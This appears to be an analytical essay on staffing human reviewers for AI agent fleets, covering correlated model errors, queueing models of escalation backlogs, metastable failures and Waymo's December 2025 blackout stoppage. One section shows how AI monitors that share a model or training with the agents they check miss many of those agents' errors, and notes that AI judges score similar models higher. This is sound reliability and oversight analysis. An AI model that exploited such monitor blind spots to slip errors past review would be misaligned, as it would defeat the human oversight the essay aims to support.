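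Knight and Leveson acknowledge other limits of their experiment, which tested a single problem with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They never claimed that separate versions are useless, and by their counts, a majority vote among three of the programs would have failed nearly 20 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a system about 30 times as reliable as the real one.

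Longer testing does not easily show how far a particular set of programs can be trusted. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make similar errors, because otherwise the disagreement reveals the problem. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no result has also failed. For an agent fleet with human reviewers, a wrong majority result and a disagreement that leaves no result are both failures, but only the disagreement can trigger an escalation.

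### Errors that language models share

Language models from different companies are a little like Knight and Leveson's programs, because different teams build them for the same purpose, often with similar training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where questions had more options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

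Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that use language models to screen job applicants, with each employer interviewing its top quarter. If 20 employers picked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model instead, around 20% got none. Similarly, if an operator passes failed tasks from one model to the next, certain tasks could fail on every model and end up with the reviewers.

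Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tackle a problem with simple agreement, which is that two accurate models agree often just because both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right 81% of the time. Their measure, called CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

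A CAPA value of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every answer, and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity increased with ability, even though they compared only models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this increase. However, the study used multiple-choice tests, and an agent's mistakes over a long task may follow a different pattern.

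Work from 2026 generally supports these findings. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecast errors. If the errors of every pair of k forecasts have correlation ρ, averaging the forecasts reduces error as much as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, that is about 1.2 independent forecasts, slightly below the paper's own estimate of 1.3. Consulting three models therefore gives a user little more protection from error than consulting one.

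An operator also needs to know how often all the models are wrong together, which correlations between pairs of models don't show. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a proof that pairwise figures cannot determine this. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, all three could be wrong together in a quarter of cases or in none. The operator therefore has to count directly the cases in which all the models are wrong.

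### Failures that send no escalation

A common-mode failure floods the reviewers only if the agents detect it. An outage is easy to detect because the agent's call returns an error. A wrong exchange rate in a shared database may look normal, so every agent that uses it continues without requesting a review. Reliability engineers often give detected and undetected failures separate values of β, and the same split is useful for agents.

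Many faults fall between these extremes. If a fault affects 300 agents and 90% of them detect it, the reviewers get 270 requests while 30 agents continue with wrong results. The reviewers may well resolve all 270 and believe the incident is over.

A mostly silent fault can last for weeks. Anthropic introduced the first of the 2025 bugs in Claude on August 5 and first deployed a fix on September 4. The company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Early complaints from users looked like ordinary variation, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to one cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

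A silent fault can make the reviewers' queue look better than usual. If 300 agents in the example fleet become wrongly confident and stop asking for help, requests fall from about 100 an hour to 70. Random variation usually moves the hourly count by no more than about 20 from the average, so an operator who investigates unusually quiet hours could catch this drop. They would still miss a fault that leaves the agents' ordinary requests unchanged.

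When someone discovers the fault, all the affected work needs checking at once. If those 300 agents each finish five tasks a day and the fault lasts a week, people may have to check 10,500 results. At six minutes each, that takes 1,050 hours, and it may be too late to reverse some of the mistakes.

Operators can try to catch confident errors with a monitor, a second AI system that checks agents' actions and escalates those that look wrong. A monitor that uses the same model as the agent may share the mistaken belief that caused the error. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests AI judges that differ only in their seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for judges built on different models. Adding a second judge that differed only in seed to a panel was worth just 0.11 of an independent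 judge.

Suppose an agent and its monitor are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, the monitor would miss 10% of the agent's errors. It would miss about 44% if the correlation between their errors were 0.38, and about 32% if it were 0.24. Using a different model as the monitor helps, but it would still miss about three times as many errors as an independent monitor.

Other studies found similar results. Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family scored a small Qwen model above a larger, more accurate Llama model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another type of AI system that grades written work. The language models repeated nearly all of that system's confident errors, even when they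 could use more effort on each case.

These studies probably overstate the problem for monitors that have better evidence than the agent. A monitor that compares a payment with the signed invoice, or runs a test on new code, can catch an error that it would have made itself. Checking can also be easier than doing the task. A monitor that only rereads the agent's reasoning has neither advantage. If such a monitor runs on the same provider's servers as the agent, a single serving bug can degrade both at once.

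## What simultaneous requests do to a staffing plan

The 14 reviewers for the example fleet have spare time equal to four people's work. That is enough when requests bunch up by chance, but if a shared fault makes a fifth of the fleet ask for help at once, the reviewers need hours to catch up. Under some conditions the backlog produces new requests, and reviewers may then remain backlogged even after someone has fixed the fault.

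### A small correlation in a large fleet

Suppose each of N agents has a probability p of asking for help in a given interval. If the agents are independent, the number of requests has a variance of Np(1 − p). If every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

Var = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

This follows from the rule that the variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every pair, with each pair counted twice. Each of the N agents contributes p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρp(1 − p).

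In the example fleet of 1,000 agents, p is 0.01 for a six-minute interval. With a correlation of 0.01, when one agent asks, the chance that any other particular agent asks in the same interval is about 2% instead of 1%. This small increase applies to almost 500,000 pairs of agents, so the standard deviation rises from about 3.1 requests to 10.4, while the average stays at 10.

| Agents | Average requests in 6 minutes | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with a correlation of 0.01 |
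| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 995 |

Most of the saving from pooling disappears when agents are correlated. The number of pairs grows with the square of the fleet size, so once N is well above 1/ρ, here 100 agents, the standard deviation grows in proportion to N. An operator that set spare reviewers at the same multiple of the standard deviation as before would need roughly 23 reviewers for 1,000 agents and 226 for 10,000, which is nearly the same number per agent.

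Even 23 could be badly wrong, because the variance doesn't show how the extra requests are spread over time. Suppose a random half of the intervals are busy, and each agent has a 2% chance of making a request in a busy interval and no chance in a quiet one. The correlation is about 0.01, and 14 reviewers would fall behind in the busy intervals and catch up in the quiet ones. The beta-factor model with 1% of failures shared gives a similar correlation, but all 1,000 agents make requests at the same time about once every six weeks, which is far too many for 14 reviewers to handle.

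The second fleet is also harder to recognize from its records. Any given month has about an even chance of containing no shared failure. An operator who estimated ρ from a month without one would get a value near zero and conclude that the standard formulas apply. For rare, large events, estimating how long the reviewers would need to recover from one is more useful than estimating ρ.

### How long a backlog takes to clear

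Suppose a share f of the fleet asks for help at the same moment, which adds fN requests to the queue. With c reviewers who each finish μ requests an hour, the team finishes cμ an hour. Meanwhile λ new requests arrive, so the backlog falls by only cμ − λ an hour. The time to clear it is

T = fN / (cμ − λ)

If 20% of the 1,000 agents ask at once, the backlog is 200 requests. Fourteen reviewers finish 140 requests an hour while 100 new ones arrive, so they reduce the backlog by 40 an hour and clear it in 5 hours. Clearing it in 15 minutes would take 90 reviewers, because they would have to reduce the backlog at a rate of 800 an hour while also handling 100 new requests an hour.

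| Time to clear the backlog if 20% ask at once | Reviewers for 1,000 agents | Reviewers for 10,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 14 | 140 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 300 |
| 30 minutes | 50 | 500 |
| 15 minutes | 90 | 900 |

On an ordinary day, only ten of the 90 would be busy on average, so most operators couldn't justify the cost of keeping them all on duty.

The 200 stuck agents also delay requests from other agents. If reviewers take requests in order, the last of the 200 waits about 86 minutes, and an unrelated request that arrives just after the fault waits behind all of them. Waits then shrink gradually over the 5 hours. About 500 ordinary requests arrive in that time, and roughly 480 of them wait more than three minutes, compared with about 57 on a normal day. An agent unaffected by the original fault can therefore miss the deadline for an urgent payment while it waits for approval.

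A larger fleet takes longer to recover if its operator follows the square-root rule. With 10,000 agents and 113 reviewers, a fault that stops 20% of the fleet leaves a backlog of 2,000. The team can reduce this by 130 an hour, so it needs about 15 hours. To see the general pattern, let r be the number of requests one agent sends in an hour. The offered load is then Nr/μ, and the rule provides β√(Nr/μ) spare reviewers, where β is the operator's chosen safety margin. Each spare reviewer removes μ requests an hour from the backlog, which gives

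T = f√N / (β√(rμ))

The backlog from a shared failure is proportional to fleet size, but spare capacity grows only with the square root of fleet size. The time to clear the backlog therefore also grows with the square root, and a fleet of 100,000 agents would need about 50 hours. This slow recovery comes from the same staffing rule that lets a large fleet run with fewer supervisors per agent on ordinary days.

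These times are too long if stopped agents send no other requests while they wait. With 200 of the 1,000 agents stopped, new requests arrive at about 80 an hour instead of 100. Allowing for this cuts the clearing time from 5 hours to about 4 for the example fleet, from 15 to about 9 for 10,000 agents, and from 50 to about 18 for 100,000. The larger fleets still recover more slowly. The simple formula is safer for planning, because the missed work often goes to other agents or waits until the stopped agents restart, and it still generates its usual requests.

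### What batches do to economies of scale

The clearing-time formula treats a flood as a single event. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2025) studies a queue that receives one batch after another. The paper is a later, more general version of *Beyond Safety Drivers*. The original problem was a driverless car that needs help and sends many possible versions of the next few seconds to different people, so one car's request becomes a batch of tasks.

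In their model, batches may arrive at irregular times and vary in size around a typical size n. All tasks join one queue, reviewers take them in order, and handling times are independent. Suppose the operator employs k reviewers for each task in a typical batch, or kn in total, and wants the smallest k that keeps the probability that all reviewers are busy below a target.

Two shortcuts give the wrong number of reviewers. Multiplying the number of batches an hour by the batch size, n, and using the result as an ordinary arrival rate gives too few, because it ignores that the tasks arrive together. Finding the staff needed if each batch contained a single task, then multiplying by n, gives too many, because it treats the tasks as if they went to n separate teams that could not help one another.

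Daw and colleagues find the right answer by letting n grow. They prove that the number of tasks in the system, divided by n, then behaves like the water level in a reservoir, jumping when a batch arrives and draining along a predictable curve until the next one. While the level is above k, every reviewer is busy and it falls at a constant rate of kμ. Below k, some reviewers are free, and it falls more and more slowly.

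The draining is predictable because long and short handling times average out within a large batch. When the next batch arrives stays random however large the batches are, so the main source of risk never averages out. The probability that all reviewers are busy becomes the probability that the level is above k, which depends on k but not on n. If batches double in size, the operator must double the number of reviewers to keep k, and therefore the service, the same.

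Suppose a fault stops 300 agents and 90 reviewers are free to respond. All 90 stay busy until only 90 requests remain, which takes about 14 minutes. If the fault stops 600 agents, reaching that point takes 34 minutes, and the team would need 180 reviewers to bring the time all of them stay busy back to 14. If faults still stopped 300 agents but happened twice as often, 90 reviewers would still need 14 minutes for each one, provided the faults rarely overlapped. Keeping to 14 minutes therefore requires more reviewers when faults get larger, but not when they only become more frequent.

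Some economies of scale remain when batches grow more slowly than total demand. If the total arrival rate is m and batch size grows like m^ν, with ν between 0 and 1, the number of spare reviewers has to grow like m^((1 + ν)/2). This is the square-root rule when ν is 0 and direct proportion when ν is 1. In a simulated system that receives 100,000 tasks per unit of time, batches of ten require nearly 700 more workers than single arrivals do, which is less than 1% of the staff. If the same tasks arrive in batches of 100,000, the system needs nearly twice the staff and still performs worse. Small groups of related requests are therefore a minor problem for a large team, but groups that make up a large share of its work are a serious one.

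The theorem applies regardless of where a batch comes from, including when 300 vehicles send one request each. But the source affects the cost, because an operator can keep the number of tasks one car sends fixed as the fleet grows. Daw and colleagues conclude that remote help can then become cheaper per vehicle. If the number of tasks per incident grows with the fleet, they conclude that remote help is proportionally no more economical than a safety driver in every car. A fault in shared software tends to stop a certain share of the fleet, so its batches grow with the fleet unless the operator prevents it.

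The comparison with safety drivers overstates the staffing burden, because 90 reviewers for 1,000 agents is still far fewer than one per agent. But the operator can no longer expect each reviewer to cover more agents as the fleet grows.

The model is also less suited to shared faults because it measures the share of time that all reviewers are busy, which a rare flood barely changes. One backlog of 5 hours every 1,000 hours adds at most half a percentage point, so an operator could meet a long-run target and still fail in every flood. The operator should set a separate target for how quickly reviewers recover from an event of a given size.

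The model also assumes that handling times are independent. Daw and colleagues suspect that weak dependence within a batch would make little difference, but requests with the same cause are likely to have strongly dependent handling times. In that case, handling time can matter as much as the number of reviewers. If the cause is unfamiliar and each of the 200 requests takes 12 minutes, 14 reviewers need 10 hours instead of 5. If one reviewer quickly works out the cause and tells the others, so that each request takes one minute, the reviewers need about 50 minutes.

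According to Daw and colleagues, a service that receives requests in large batches can make people wait even though its staff are idle much of the time. They apply their results to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City, where positive tests arrived in batches. The tracing agency had hired above national recommendations, which they find brought significant benefits. They suggest the agency might have done better still if the data had reached tracers in a different pattern. An agent operator can sometimes change when requests arrive, for example by staggering 500 jobs that would otherwise all start at midnight, but it can't stagger the requests caused by an unexpected fault.

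Requests can act as a batch without arriving at exactly the same moment. Daw and colleagues show that the number of requests in a burst can stay the same as the burst becomes shorter, and argue that bursts of seconds or minutes are effectively instantaneous when staffing decisions last for hours. A slow burst can cause nearly as much trouble. When the 500 agents get stuck one by one on a supplier's redesigned site, the backlog peaks at about 360 after two and a half hours. But 14 reviewers with room for 40 extra requests an hour still need about 12.5 hours to handle all 500, the same as if all the requests had arrived at once.

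### Requests that trigger other requests

In an outage, one outside event causes all the requests, but requests can also cause one another. The standard model for this is the Hawkes process, in which each arrival raises the rate of further arrivals by an amount that fades over time. Daw and Pender (2017), in *Queues Driven by Hawkes Processes*, apply it to trending internet traffic and arrivals at nightclubs. An agent fleet could behave similarly if an agent stops partway through a job and leaves a shared file locked, so that the next agent to need the file also has to ask for help.

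*Infinite-server queues with Hawkes input* (Koops, Saxena and colleagues, 2017) treats such arrivals as a family tree, in which each request triggers a random number of others, which may trigger more in turn. If each request directly triggers m others on average, and m is below 1, the average arrival rate is the original rate divided by 1 − m (*Functional central limit theorems for stationary Hawkes processes and application to infinite-server queues*, 2016). If m is 0.2, the example fleet's 100 requests an hour become 125, and the 14 reviewers are busy 89% of the time instead of 71%. When m reaches about 0.29, the total reaches 140 an hour and the reviewers can no longer keep up.

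The cause of a very short burst makes little difference to staffing. Daw, Hampshire and Pender's argument about bursts applies whether an outside event or the requests themselves drive it. The cause matters in a longer burst because fast answers may stop it from growing if requests are triggering more requests. A reviewer who frees the first locked file within a minute prevents every request that would have followed from it, but answering one agent quickly during an outage doesn't help the others. An operator can't easily identify the cause by counting requests, since both causes produce clusters.

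Planning for self-exciting requests is difficult because there is no convenient equivalent of Erlang C. Daw and Pender, like Koops and colleagues, assume unlimited servers, so no request in their models ever waits. *Steady-State Analysis and Online Learning for Queues with Hawkes Arrivals* (2023) notes that recent studies have found self-exciting arrivals in many real queues, but that exact results are hard to obtain when the number of servers is limited. It proves more general results for a single server. In a standard Hawkes process, a request also triggers others whether or not someone has answered it. In a fleet, a request probably triggers more the longer it waits, so a backlog can generate more requests.

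### Why a backlog can outlast its cause

A failure is metastable if a temporary event overloads a computer system and the overload continues after the event ends. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) introduced a common framework for these failures, which engineers had previously known by many names. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) found 21 of them in more than 600 incident reports. They most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and they accounted for 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, written by employees of a large cloud company, describes such failures as rare but able to spread from one system to others.

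Repeated requests are the best-known cause of overload that continues after capacity recovers. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a server that can answer 1,000 requests a second receives 700. Its capacity then drops temporarily to 600, so requests time out and clients send them again, which doubles the load to 1,400. That is still more than the server can handle when its capacity returns to 1,000.

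Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulate a server that can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. The load rises to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returns to 9.5, but 600 seconds later the queue is still full and the server does almost no useful work. With about 90 requests in the queue, a new one waits about 9 seconds, so clients give up and retry just before the server reaches their requests. When Alvaro and colleagues reduced the incoming load to 8 a second, the queue cleared quickly. They point out that standard queues without retries, including the model behind Erlang C, cannot fail this way. In such a queue, any backlog eventually clears if capacity exceeds demand.

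Changing when requests are retried or which are answered first can also prevent a lasting backlog, without adding capacity. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a server that can answer 35 requests per step and receives 30, while clients retry every four steps. The server recovers from a small surge. After a larger one, the backlog grows without limit, partly because the server spends time on repeats of requests it has already answered. The failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed attempt, or if the server answers original requests before repeats. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer the second remedy because it avoids the extra delay.

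One explanation for metastable failures is that parts of a system each try to recover in a sensible way but disrupt one another. It is reasonable for a client to retry when it gets no response and for a server to answer the requests it receives, but together these behaviors can keep the system overloaded. Such conflicts can also cause problems other than a long queue. At a large gaming platform, one made the number of active servers swing up and down.

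Repeated requests can overload a human review queue too. If 200 waiting agents each repeat their request every 15 minutes, they send 800 duplicates an hour. People recognize a repeat faster than a server does, but even at 30 seconds each, closing the duplicates adds 6.7 hours of work every hour. The 14 reviewers have 4 spare working hours between them each hour, or 6 if the stopped agents send no other requests, so the backlog grows. With 100 waiting agents, the duplicates take 3.3 hours and the backlog shrinks. Software that allows each agent only one open request would prevent this particular problem.

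Reviewers can also waste time on requests that are too old to matter. Suppose 200 agents send requests at once, and each agent gives up after 10 minutes but its request stays in the queue. The reviewers answer about 23 of them in time, and for the next four hours or more, nearly every request they reach has expired. If the software deleted expired requests, the queue would be nearly back to normal after 10 minutes. The other 177 agents would get no answer, which may or may not be acceptable, but their answers would have come too late anyway.

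Agents can also obstruct one another while they wait. A stopped car blocks the cars behind it, and some of those may ask for help. Herbold's simulated software teams have a similar loop, in which unanswered escalations lead agents to escalate more often. Let g be the number of extra requests that each waiting agent causes in an hour, after subtracting the ones it would normally have sent itself. The backlog then grows instead of shrinking once it exceeds

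B = (cμ − λ) / g

If each waiting agent causes one extra request every two hours, g is 0.5 and the tipping point for the example fleet is 80 waiting agents, or 8% of the fleet. The backlog from a fault that stops 50 agents clears by itself, but the backlog from one that stops 200 keeps growing even if someone repairs the fault at once. For 10,000 agents and 113 reviewers, the tipping point is 260 waiting agents, or 2.6% of the fleet. The square-root rule therefore makes a large fleet more vulnerable to this kind of failure, as well as slower to recover from an ordinary backlog.

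This model is simplified, because real obstruction stops growing once every car on the street is blocked. It still helps explain why reducing new requests can work better than handling them faster. In the simulation by Alvaro and colleagues, cutting the load from 9.5 to 8 requests a second raised the server's spare capacity from 0.5 to 2 requests a second. If an operator paused enough healthy agents to halve new requests from 100 to 50 an hour, 14 reviewers could clear an ordinary backlog of 200 in 2.2 hours instead of 5.

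Spending less time on each request can make a backlog grow, because hurried reviewers make more mistakes and some of these come back as new work. If reviewers took four minutes per request instead of six, 14 of them could finish 210 an hour and clear a backlog of 200 in less than 2 hours, even with 100 more arriving each hour. But if one answer in 30 later requires an hour of repairs, the repairs add two minutes per request and cancel the gain. If one in ten does, each request takes 10 minutes of human time in total, and the team can finish only 84 an hour, fewer than the 100 that arrive.

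Bartolucci and Vivo model this trade-off for people who check AI output. In their model, a reviewer checks a draft only if its estimated risk of error is above

π* = θ / (κK)

θ is the cost of a reviewer's time, which rises with congestion, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. The reviewer stops checking when the remaining risk falls to the threshold π*. In the paper's illustration, π* rises from about 11% to 33%, so the drafts that reviewers do check leave with three times as much remaining risk.

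For a draft with a 50% chance of error, their formula cuts the checking time from about 47 minutes to 13. That saves 34 minutes, but the extra errors add an average of 20 minutes of repairs later. The average wait still rises from 45 minutes to 106, although the team is busy only 62% of the time. In this case, hurrying saves some human time overall, so it wouldn't keep a backlog going by itself. If the average repair took more than about two and a half hours instead of one and a half, the same cut in checking would add more work than it saved.

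Bartolucci and Vivo's model probably understates the danger of a flood of requests. It omits repeated requests, which they leave for future work, along with the possibility that delays and repeated requests sustain each other. Their formula also describes a steady state, in which repair work arrives as fast as reviewers create it. After a sudden flood, much of the repair work may arrive hours or days later, when the queue looks normal again and any extra reviewers have gone home.

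## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

Between December 2025 and July 2026, large groups of robotaxis stopped together twice in San Francisco and once in Wuhan, China. The first stoppage, during a blackout in San Francisco, was at least partly a staffing failure. Cars waited in the road because Waymo's reviewers could not answer their requests fast enough. More reviewers would probably have helped little in the other two stoppages. In Wuhan the cars had apparently lost their connection to their operator, and in San Francisco on July 4 they were stuck in traffic, some with empty batteries.

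### The San Francisco blackout, hour by hour

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The best evidence about the robotaxis comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi passenger service. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on January 30. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive.

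| Time | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross with few problems | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3:00 pm | City dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
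| 4:00 pm | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still serving the city | Mass Transit |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests to reviewers rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo delays by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call the hotline about a car blocking a fire crew, and one is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
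| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the same fire | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports to the city about robotaxis peak | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all locations are clear | Mass Transit |

Some traffic lights had been out for five hours before the queue became a serious problem. Waymo doesn't explain why requests jumped at about 5 pm. The sun had set shortly before, so darkness may have made the cars less certain about intersections, and evening traffic may have made things harder. The city's records show that a few cars were already causing trouble in the early afternoon, when Waymo says it had no notable issues.

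Reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended service. Suspension stops new trips, but cars already out still have to park or return to a depot, and many had to cross more dark intersections to do so. Some reports may also have come late because people often call only after a car has blocked the street for a while. An operator that suspends service should still expect many requests for another hour or two.

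Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per vehicle. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo counts 62 cars that someone had to retrieve, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of stalled cars and reported more than 1,500, nearly twice as many cars as were in the area.

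### How one rule sent many cars to one queue

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, the car also sends a reviewer a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and they worked well in smaller outages.

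The confirmation rule adds little work when one traffic light fails and a few cars pass it. In a blackout, it puts every car in the area in the same queue, because they all run the same software and meet the same unusual situation. In reliability engineering terms, the blackout was the root cause and the confirmation rule was part of the coupling factor.

A confirmation also solves less than most answers do. One good answer may let an agent stuck on a supplier's new order form finish the job, but a car cleared to cross one dark intersection soon reaches another and may have to ask again. New requests keep coming for as long as the power is out and the cars keep driving, so reviewers don't have a fixed number to work through.

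Suppose a blackout affects 300 of the 1,000 agents in the example fleet, and each sends a confirmation request every half hour instead of its usual request every 10 hours. That makes 600 requests an hour, or 10 hours of work every hour even if each confirmation takes only one minute. The other 700 agents still send their usual 7 hours of work, so the 14 reviewers would fall further behind until the power returned or the operator took cars off the road. Cars that block one another can also prolong a backlog.

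### How short of reviewers was Waymo?

The closest staffing figure is from February 2026, two months after the blackout, when Waymo said it had about 70 people on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They included its Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and emergency services. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the staff worked from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and only the US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle.

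Calculating the reviewer shortage on December 20 would require the number of requests in each hour, how long each took to handle, and how many reviewers were available. Waymo has published none of these figures. Senator Markey's office asked seven American companies with automated vehicles how often their remote staff help, and all seven refused to say.

The only relevant count Waymo has given is that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If all the crossings took place in the six hours before Waymo suspended service, and each produced a request that took two minutes to handle, the requests would have kept an average of about 39 reviewers busy. Probably not every crossing produced a request, because Waymo describes the confirmations as occasional. If one in five did, eight people could have handled the average load.

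A team of 70 would look large enough on either assumption, but the cars still had to wait. Requests may have been much more concentrated than the average suggests. At twice the average rate, the first assumption gives 78 people, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide in February. A reviewer may also have needed far longer than two minutes to judge a crowded intersection in the dark, and many of the 70 would have been busy with cars in other cities. The published figures aren't detailed enough to determine which of these explanations is right, or whether ten more reviewers would have been enough or Waymo needed several times as many.

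City supervisors asked about this at a hearing on March 2, 2026. Waymo's director of product management told them that the company analyzes demand in detail and can add reviewers to match. If Waymo had such a system in December, it did not add enough people in time. According to a summary by the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when it would have more capacity.

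### What Waymo and the city each counted

Waymo argues that the 1,593 stops should not be read as a measure of the harm its cars did. The state defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says that in practice the count includes cars held up by erratic drivers, crowded merges or another stationary vehicle, and that nobody can tell without expert review whether a car needed the help it got. Even if all 1,593 stops had been at dark signals, at least three quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no stop that long.

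This is a fair objection to the total, but Waymo's figure of 96% has a similar weakness. It is the share of stops that ended without a retrieval, and it doesn't show how long they lasted, since a three-minute stop and a fifty-minute stop both count as resolved. The only certain figure is a minimum of 53 hours of stationary cars, based on two minutes per stop, and the real total could be several times that.

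The city counted 42 incidents with robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one vehicle, and seven described a Waymo blocking public transit, in one case for 41 minutes. SFMTA believes these figures are far too low, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork and transit controllers heard of more cases than they wrote down. It also lists at least four incidents in which first responders moved a robotaxi, while Waymo knows of two.

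The counts of 42 and 1,593 don't contradict each other because they measure different things. Many of the stops probably didn't bother anyone enough to call, and some serious ones went unreported. Records of how long each stop lasted and where it happened would settle most of the disagreement, but the city can't see them because Waymo treats them as confidential. At a regulator's conference on January 9, a Waymo representative declined to give even the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo voluntarily released the three main figures three weeks later.

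Between about 3 and 8 pm, city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call took 53 minutes. According to SFCTA's summary of the hearing, Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests from its cars. California has since begun to require an answer within 30 seconds.

A jammed hotline makes a backlog more harmful because callers know which cars are most urgent. A reviewer who sees a queue of similar requests can't easily tell that one car is in front of an ambulance. On December 20, Waymo got some of that information from the mayor's text messages to an executive. Waymo had been warned six months earlier, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

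### Software, management or the queue itself

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the problem during the blackout was an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars that needed help at once. He said the blackout did not seem to expose a software failure. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles started having problems.

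The timeline supports him on the delay. Waymo's facilities had lost power by 3 pm, and almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. If a backlog grows steadily, an operator that stops new requests after 10 minutes has less than a fifth of the backlog it would have after 55. In practice, a suspension doesn't stop new requests immediately, as the evening reports to the city showed, so there is a further reason to begin early.

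Software and management are harder to separate than Koopman suggests, because Waymo wrote the confirmation rule into its software and kept it while the fleet grew. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the company's performance and argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to cross without the check. Whether that would have been safe depends on how often reviewers tell a car not to go, which Waymo hasn't published either. If they almost always say yes, the check adds a lot of delay and little safety. If they refuse one request in 20, removing the check could have sent hundreds of cars into intersections when it was unsafe to cross.

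In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith offers three possible explanations for the stalled cars. The blackout might have cut their wireless connections. The reviewers might have been able to reach the cars but had no advice that the driving software would accept. Or Waymo might have lacked a good way to sort, queue and reassign requests once they exceeded its capacity, which could have made the delays much longer than a shortage of people alone would have.

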